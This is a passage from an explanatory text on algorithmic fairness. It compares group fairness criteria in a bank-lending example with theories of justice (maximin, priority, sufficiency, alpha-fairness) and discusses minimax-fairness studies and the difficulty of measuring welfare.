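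However, a no-harm rule has a serious drawback because it measures harm against the original system. Suppose the bank can make only 90 loans, and group A's higher rate results from years of favouritism. Moving six loans to group B would help as many repayers as it hurt, but the rule forbids it because it would increase errors in group A. The levelling-down objection does not support that prohibition, since people in group B would gain from the change. Like the criteria, the rule also protects only group averages, so the bank could take loans from some repayers in group A and give them to others in the same group.

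## Can group criteria be built on other theories of justice?

Minimum rates and no-harm rules relax the demand for equality, but they still use a rate, such as the true positive rate, to measure how a group fares. One can instead measure how decisions affect people, and then use a theory of justice to decide how groups should compare. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method for constructing group criteria. Depending on how the effects are measured and which theory is used, the method yields either the standard criteria or criteria based on maximin, priority or sufficiency.

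### Four choices

To use the recipe, someone has to choose:

- **A measure of benefit, U.** This states what each combination of decision and outcome is worth to the person affected. For a loan there are four values: w₁₁ for an approved repayer, w₁₀ for an approved defaulter, w₀₁ for a refused repayer and w₀₀ for a refused defaulter.
- **The feature on which claims differ, J.** People with the same J have equal claims to the benefit, perhaps because they are equally deserving or equally in need. If everyone has the same claim, there is no J.
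- **The groups.** They must be socially salient, and membership must plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. This would exclude Hedden's two rooms, since being in a room affects neither a person's coin nor their score.
- **A pattern.** This states how the groups' average benefits should compare.

An egalitarian pattern gives the condition that Loi and colleagues called fair equality of chances, under which people with the same J have the same expected benefit in every group. Baumann and Heitz later extended the principle to demographic parity, by allowing cases with no J, and to equal true positive rates, by allowing some values of J not to count. In their scheme the benefit was still either the decision or the outcome, and equality was the only pattern. The new framework, by Baumann and colleagues including Loi, lets the benefit depend on both and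 allows other patterns.

### The standard criteria as special cases

Demographic parity follows if only the decision matters and everyone has the same claim. If an approval is worth w₁ to anybody and a refusal w₀, a group's average benefit is

$$w_0 + (w_1 - w_0) \times P(D=1 \mid G)$$

If w₁ differs from w₀ and each has the same value in both groups, the groups' averages are equal exactly when their approval rates are equal. The criterion therefore assumes that a loan is worth as much to someone who will default as to someone who will repay.

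For equal true positive rates, only people who would repay have a claim. Their average benefit is

$$w_{01} + (w_{11} - w_{01}) \times P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G)$$

which is equal across groups when the true positive rates are. This assumes that a loan is worth the same to repayers in both groups. It also assumes that the consequences for defaulters do not matter, whether the loan helped them for a while or left them in debt.

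Predictive parity compares only approved applicants, whose average benefit is

$$w_{10} + (w_{11} - w_{10}) \times P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G)$$

As in the derivation by Heidari and colleagues, the benefit depends on whether the borrower repays, and approval is what gives people equal claims.

These conditions are weak. The second formula requires only that w₁₁ and w₀₁ differ, so it yields equal true positive rates even if the loan ruins everyone who takes it. The bank would then satisfy the criterion by ruining the same share of repayers in each group. Anyone who endorses equal true positive rates because loans are good for people is adding a belief that the formula does not contain.

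Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) state that "All standard group fairness criteria are based on egalitarianism" in *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*, a short workshop version of a longer paper. A footnote in the longer paper qualifies this. In the strict form of calibration, each group's repayment rate must equal the score itself, which is a stronger requirement than equality between the groups. The other criteria do require only equality between groups, but the theory behind them is not necessarily egalitarian.

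### Equal decisions and unequal benefits

In the bank example, suppose an approved repayer gains 1, an approved defaulter loses 1 because of the debt and the damaged credit record, and a refused applicant neither gains nor loses. The bank approves 48 repayers and 12 defaulters in group A, for an average benefit of 0.36. In group B it approves 24 repayers and 6 defaulters, for an average of 0.18.

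To achieve demographic parity, the bank could approve 30 more people in group B. Even if it picks the more promising of those it had refused, and say 12 repay and 18 default, group B's average benefit falls to 0.12. Both groups now have a 60% approval rate, but the gap in average benefit has grown from 0.18 to 0.24. If the bank chose the 30 at random, about 7 would repay and 23 would default, and group B's average benefit would fall to about 0.02.

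With the same benefits and the bank's original decisions, the verdict also depends on whose claims count.

| People compared | Average benefit in group A | Average benefit in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| People who would repay | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| People who would default | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Approved applicants | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Group B does worse in the first two rows, group A does worse in the third, and the groups are level in the fourth. Equalising the second, third or fourth row still means equalising true positive rates, false positive rates or predictive values, respectively. Only demographic parity is no longer justified once a default does harm, because equal approval rates no longer give equal averages in the first row.

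Baumann and colleagues make the same point with a cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients serious side effects. They measure harm in years of healthy life lost over the following year. An untreated patient loses 0.4, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses none. Treatment is worthwhile for patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and the hospital treats exactly those patients. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects, so fewer of them get the drug.

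Under demographic parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients below the 50% line or stop treating majority patients above it. Treating a minority patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects would raise the patient's expected loss from 0.4 to 0.48 years. Withholding the drug from a majority patient with a 60% chance would raise that patient's expected loss from 0.32 to 0.4 years, so both groups could end up worse off. Baumann and colleagues suggest maximin instead, which would not permit a change that harms the minority.

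The example is an easy case for maximin because the hospital's cut-off is the best one for every patient. If high costs had led the hospital to treat only people with at least a 70% chance, minority patients between 50% and 70% would gain from treatment, and moving towards demographic parity could help them. The example therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that whether equal decisions help a group depends on which of its members get the extra decisions and what happens to them afterwards.

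### Five patterns and three lending policies

Patterns other than equality require comparing the available options. Suppose the bank can fund at most 90 loans and has three possible policies: keep its current decisions, approve the same number of loans in each group, or transfer ten loans from group A to the best candidates in group B. The benefits are the same as before.

| Policy | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Average benefit, A and B |
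|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 48 repayers, 12 defaulters | 24 repayers, 6 defaulters | 0.36 and 0.18 |
| Same numbers | 27 repayers, 7 defaulters | 27 repayers, 7 defaulters | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Transfer | 40 repayers, 10 defaulters | 31 repayers, 9 defaulters | 0.30 and 0.22 |

An egalitarian pattern selects the same-numbers policy, which is a case of levelling down because both groups would be better off under the transfer. Someone who wants the largest sum keeps the current policy, which totals 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the transfer and 0.40 for the same-numbers policy. Maximin selects the transfer because its figure for the worse-off group, 0.22, is the highest of the three. A sufficientarian who sets the line at 0.15 accepts all three policies, while one who sets it at 0.19 rejects the current policy.

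The prioritarian answer depends on how much priority the worse off get. Baumann and colleagues multiply the worse-off group's average by a number k greater than 1 and add the other group's average. With this formula the transfer beats the current policy if k is above 1.5. The extra weight goes to whichever group is lower, by however little, whereas for Parfit it depended on how badly off people are in absolute terms. Adding up the square roots of the averages is closer to his idea, because each further gain then counts for less. The current policy scores 1.024 and the transfer 1.017, so the current policy wins narrowly. Adding up logarithms gives more priority to the worse off and reverses the result. (Comparing sums of logarithms is the same as comparing products, which are 0.0648 for the current policy and 0.0660 for the transfer.)

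Group criteria can be built on theories other than egalitarianism, but they differ from the familiar ones. The transfer is the best policy under maximin because it does the most for the worse-off group, yet it fails every familiar criterion, so a regulator who checked only those rates would find fault with it. It gives loans to 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The true positive rates are 67% for A and 78% for B, the false positive rates are 25% and 15%, and the shares of approved applicants who repay are 80% and 78%.

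In all these comparisons, a group's average can hide members who fare very badly, as the earlier examples about sufficiency and maximin showed. The figures also measure only what the bank's decisions add to people's lives, while maximin and priority normally concern how well off people are overall. If group B were already much richer than group A, applying maximin to these gains would move loans from the poorer group to the richer one. Baumann and colleagues allow more complex measures of benefit, which could include a person's starting position, but the bank would then have to know that position.

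*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022), a companion paper by Hertweck, Baumann and others, turns the chosen pattern into a fairness score and compares it with the decision-maker's interests. Suppose the bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. The current policy earns 18, the transfer 14 and the same-numbers policy 12. If the fairness score is the lower group's average, moving from the current policy to the transfer raises the score from 0.18 to 0.22 and costs the bank 4. The same-numbers policy is worse than the transfer for both the score and the bank, so nobody who accepts this score has a reason to choose it.

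### Training for the group with the most errors

Some computer scientists have applied a version of maximin by minimising the error rate of whichever group has the highest one, an approach they call minimax fairness. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, also try to avoid needless harm by considering only efficient models, meaning those where no other available model would reduce one group's errors without increasing another's. Among these, they choose one with the lowest error rate for its worst-off group.

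No group can have a lower error rate under equal errors than under minimax, though the rates can match. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate for the worst group is 30%. Under the minimax model, no group's rate is above 30%. A model with equal errors has the same rate for every group, so that rate is also its worst and cannot be below 30%. An equal-error model is also minimax if no other model would lower every group's errors at once, a result that *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) states in a more general form.

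Martinez and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes from intensive care, using a neural network to predict which patients would die. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. They included the outcome because an ordinary model performed poorly on patients who died.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% |
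| Every group sampled equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The worst group's accuracy rises greatly, while average accuracy falls by 13 points. Whether this trade-off is good depends on how doctors use the predictions. A missed warning may lead to a death, but most patients survive, and more errors about survivors mean more false alarms. The final adjustment narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 17 to 11 points without improving the worst group's accuracy.

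Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find minimax models through a game with many rounds. In each round, one program, the learner, trains the model with the lowest weighted error. Another, the regulator, then multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηε), where ε is the group's error rate and η is the step size, so groups with higher error rates count for more in the next round. The final model is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. With four groups, about 6,900 rounds are enough to come within one percentage point of the best possible result, provided the learner finds the best model every time. No efficient method guarantees this for yes-or-no predictions, so in that case the game is only a sensible approximation.

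Diana and colleagues compared minimax with an existing method for equalising errors, using ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County and protecting groups by race and sex at once. Under minimax, the highest error rate for any group was about 32.5% and the lowest 29.5%. Under equal errors, every group did worse, with rates between 38% and 39%. These figures are for the training data, not new defendants. Equality alone doesn't explain the whole difference. A model able to add mistakes separately for each combination of race and sex could have equalised the rates at about 32.5%, so the rest of the increase came from the type of model and the method. In another test, on bicycle rentals in Seoul, equalising errors across the seasons increased them in autumn and winter without reducing them in spring or summer.

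Like a minimum true positive rate, minimax is easy to game when it concerns only one kind of error. A tool that rates every defendant low-risk, for example, has no false positives. Diana and colleagues instead capped the false positive rate and minimised overall errors. Without a cap, the highest group rate was about 37%. The tool misclassified about 39% of all defendants with a cap of 5%, and about 44% with a cap of zero.

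A larger difficulty is that the group with the most errors need not be the worst off. The bank makes 24 wrong decisions about group A and 22 about group B, so minimax would give priority to reducing errors for group A, although group B gets half as many loans and half the average benefit. Something similar happens in the American census data that Martinez and colleagues used to predict who has a high income. A simple model correctly classified 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men. Their method raised accuracy for men to 81.0% and lowered it for women to 91.9%. Men are the "worst-off group" here only because their incomes are harder to predict. Minimax error matches Rawls's concern for the worst off only if errors are what makes people badly off, and if a loan that ends in default is as bad for the borrower as a wrongful refusal.

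Both papers also take the target variable as given. Martinez and colleagues say they consider only cases where discrimination has not affected the recorded outcomes, an assumption that is doubtful for arrests and many loans.

### Parity from a social welfare function

Economists often rank outcomes with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one number. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, proposed expressing fairness in AI this way and gave a mortgage example in which maximising welfare also improved parity between groups. Leben, who had earlier matched the criteria with competing moral principles, then joined them in asking when such a formula would recommend parity. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a family of functions called alpha fairness:

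$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i$$

Here u is a person's welfare, which must be positive, and α sets how much priority the worse off receive. When α is 0, the function is the plain sum, and as α grows without limit, it approaches maximin. The square-root weighting used above corresponds to α = 0.5 and the logarithmic weighting to α = 1. The ranking of the bank's current policy and the transfer reverses when α is about 0.81.

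This model, unlike the calculation for the bank, includes people's starting positions. Each person has a welfare of b if refused and a + b if selected. If only a fixed number of people can get the good, the best policy is to select those who would raise W the most. Suppose one applicant starts at 2 and would gain 1, and a poorer one starts at 1 and would gain 0.6. By the plain sum, the richer applicant comes first because they gain more. With logarithms, selecting the richer applicant adds log(3/2) ≈ 0.41 and selecting the poorer one adds log(1.6/1) ≈ 0.47, so the poorer one comes first.

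Chen and colleagues then gave the protected group a lower starting point and spread the gains from selection evenly over a range in each group. They examined three situations.

| Situation | Gains in the protected group | Gains in the rest of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Job interviews, where the protected group tends to benefit less | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| University places, where some disadvantaged students benefit most | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
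| Mortgages, where some protected borrowers lose their homes | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Demographic parity was optimal at only one value of α, which varied with the situation and with how many people were selected. When 60% of people overall were selected for job interviews, that value was 0.833. At α = 1, a common benchmark from John Nash's work on bargaining, the best policy typically selected a larger share of the protected group than of the rest. By that standard, demographic parity often does too little for the disadvantaged. Mortgages were the exception, because only two-thirds of the protected group would gain from one and alpha fairness never favours giving people something that harms them. If lenders approved 80% of people overall, no value of α would make demographic parity optimal.

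Equal true positive rates, which the paper calls equalised odds, usually required a lower α than demographic parity when there were fewer places than qualified people. When there were as many places as qualified people, the only way to equalise the rates was to select exactly the qualified people in each group, which is what a decision-maker who cared only about accuracy would do. Predictive parity held almost automatically when places were scarce, because everyone selected was qualified. Chen and colleagues concluded that predictive parity is useful mainly in the rarer cases where more people are selected than are qualified, possibly including parole.

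These last results assume that the decision-maker selects all the qualified people in a group before any of the unqualified, which removes most of the problem. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption on the ground that qualified people are likely to benefit more. But a bank cannot always tell who is qualified. The bank in the example makes only 90 loans although 100 people would repay, and 18 of those loans still go to people who default. A fifth of its approved applicants default in each group, so predictive parity is far from automatic. The results on demographic parity are more robust because they do not depend on who is qualified.

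The exercise also does not justify any of the criteria. It starts from a value of α and works out a policy, which sometimes satisfies parity. Nobody has an independent reason to favour 0.833, and someone who did would have to give up demographic parity as soon as the number of places changed. A workshop volume, *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), makes the more optimistic claim that a suitable α can produce the desired degree of parity across several groups at once. The paper itself analyses two groups and leaves parity across all groups to further research.

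### Where do the numbers come from?

All these approaches need someone to assign numbers to benefit and harm, and small changes in those numbers can reverse the conclusion. Approving 30 more people in group B lowered its average benefit on the assumption that a default does as much harm as a repaid loan does good. If a default instead does c times as much harm, the extra approvals change the group's total benefit by 12 − 18c, an increase whenever c is below two-thirds. With c at 0.5, group B's average rises from 0.21 to 0.24. A bank would therefore need to know whether c is closer to 0.5 or 1, which surely varies from one borrower to another.

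Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, doubt that anyone can measure welfare well enough to compare people fairly. Reports of well-being depend on temperament and on how people describe themselves, and a decision-maker would also have to estimate welfare in situations that never arise, such as how well off a refused applicant would have been with the loan. Card and Smith regard any way of valuing outcomes as "inherently contested and political". Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*, share Binns's doubt that everyone values a decision equally, but add that welfare economists rarely explain how to set the weights in their formulas.

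This is a serious practical problem, but using rates does not avoid it. A regulator who requires demographic parity has in effect decided that defaulting does a borrower no harm. Rough figures that people can dispute may be better than precise rates that rest on an unexamined assumption. In the bank's case, knowing only that c is probably above two-thirds would help, even if nobody could say whether it was 0.8 or 1.2.

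Some ideas of justice do not fit the recipe. Baumann and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have by fair means, whatever pattern results. A table of benefits by group doesn't record how people acquired them. Baumann and colleagues also mention a criterion based on envy, which is met if each group prefers the decisions it gets to those it would have got as another group. This criterion compares a group's actual benefits with its benefits under different treatment, not with another group's benefits.

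Even where the recipe applies, it shows what a criterion assumes but gives no reason to accept it. As with the derivation by Heidari and colleagues, one can nearly always find a measure of benefit and a basis for claims that reproduce a given criterion. Baumann acknowledges in his thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, that choosing a criterion involves judging which inequalities are acceptable in a given context. Suppose one member of a bank's board wants equal true positive rates and another wants to maximise the average benefit of the worse-off group. Working through the four choices, they might discover that they disagree about whether people who will default have any claim to consideration. They would have to settle that by arguing about debt, responsibility and need.
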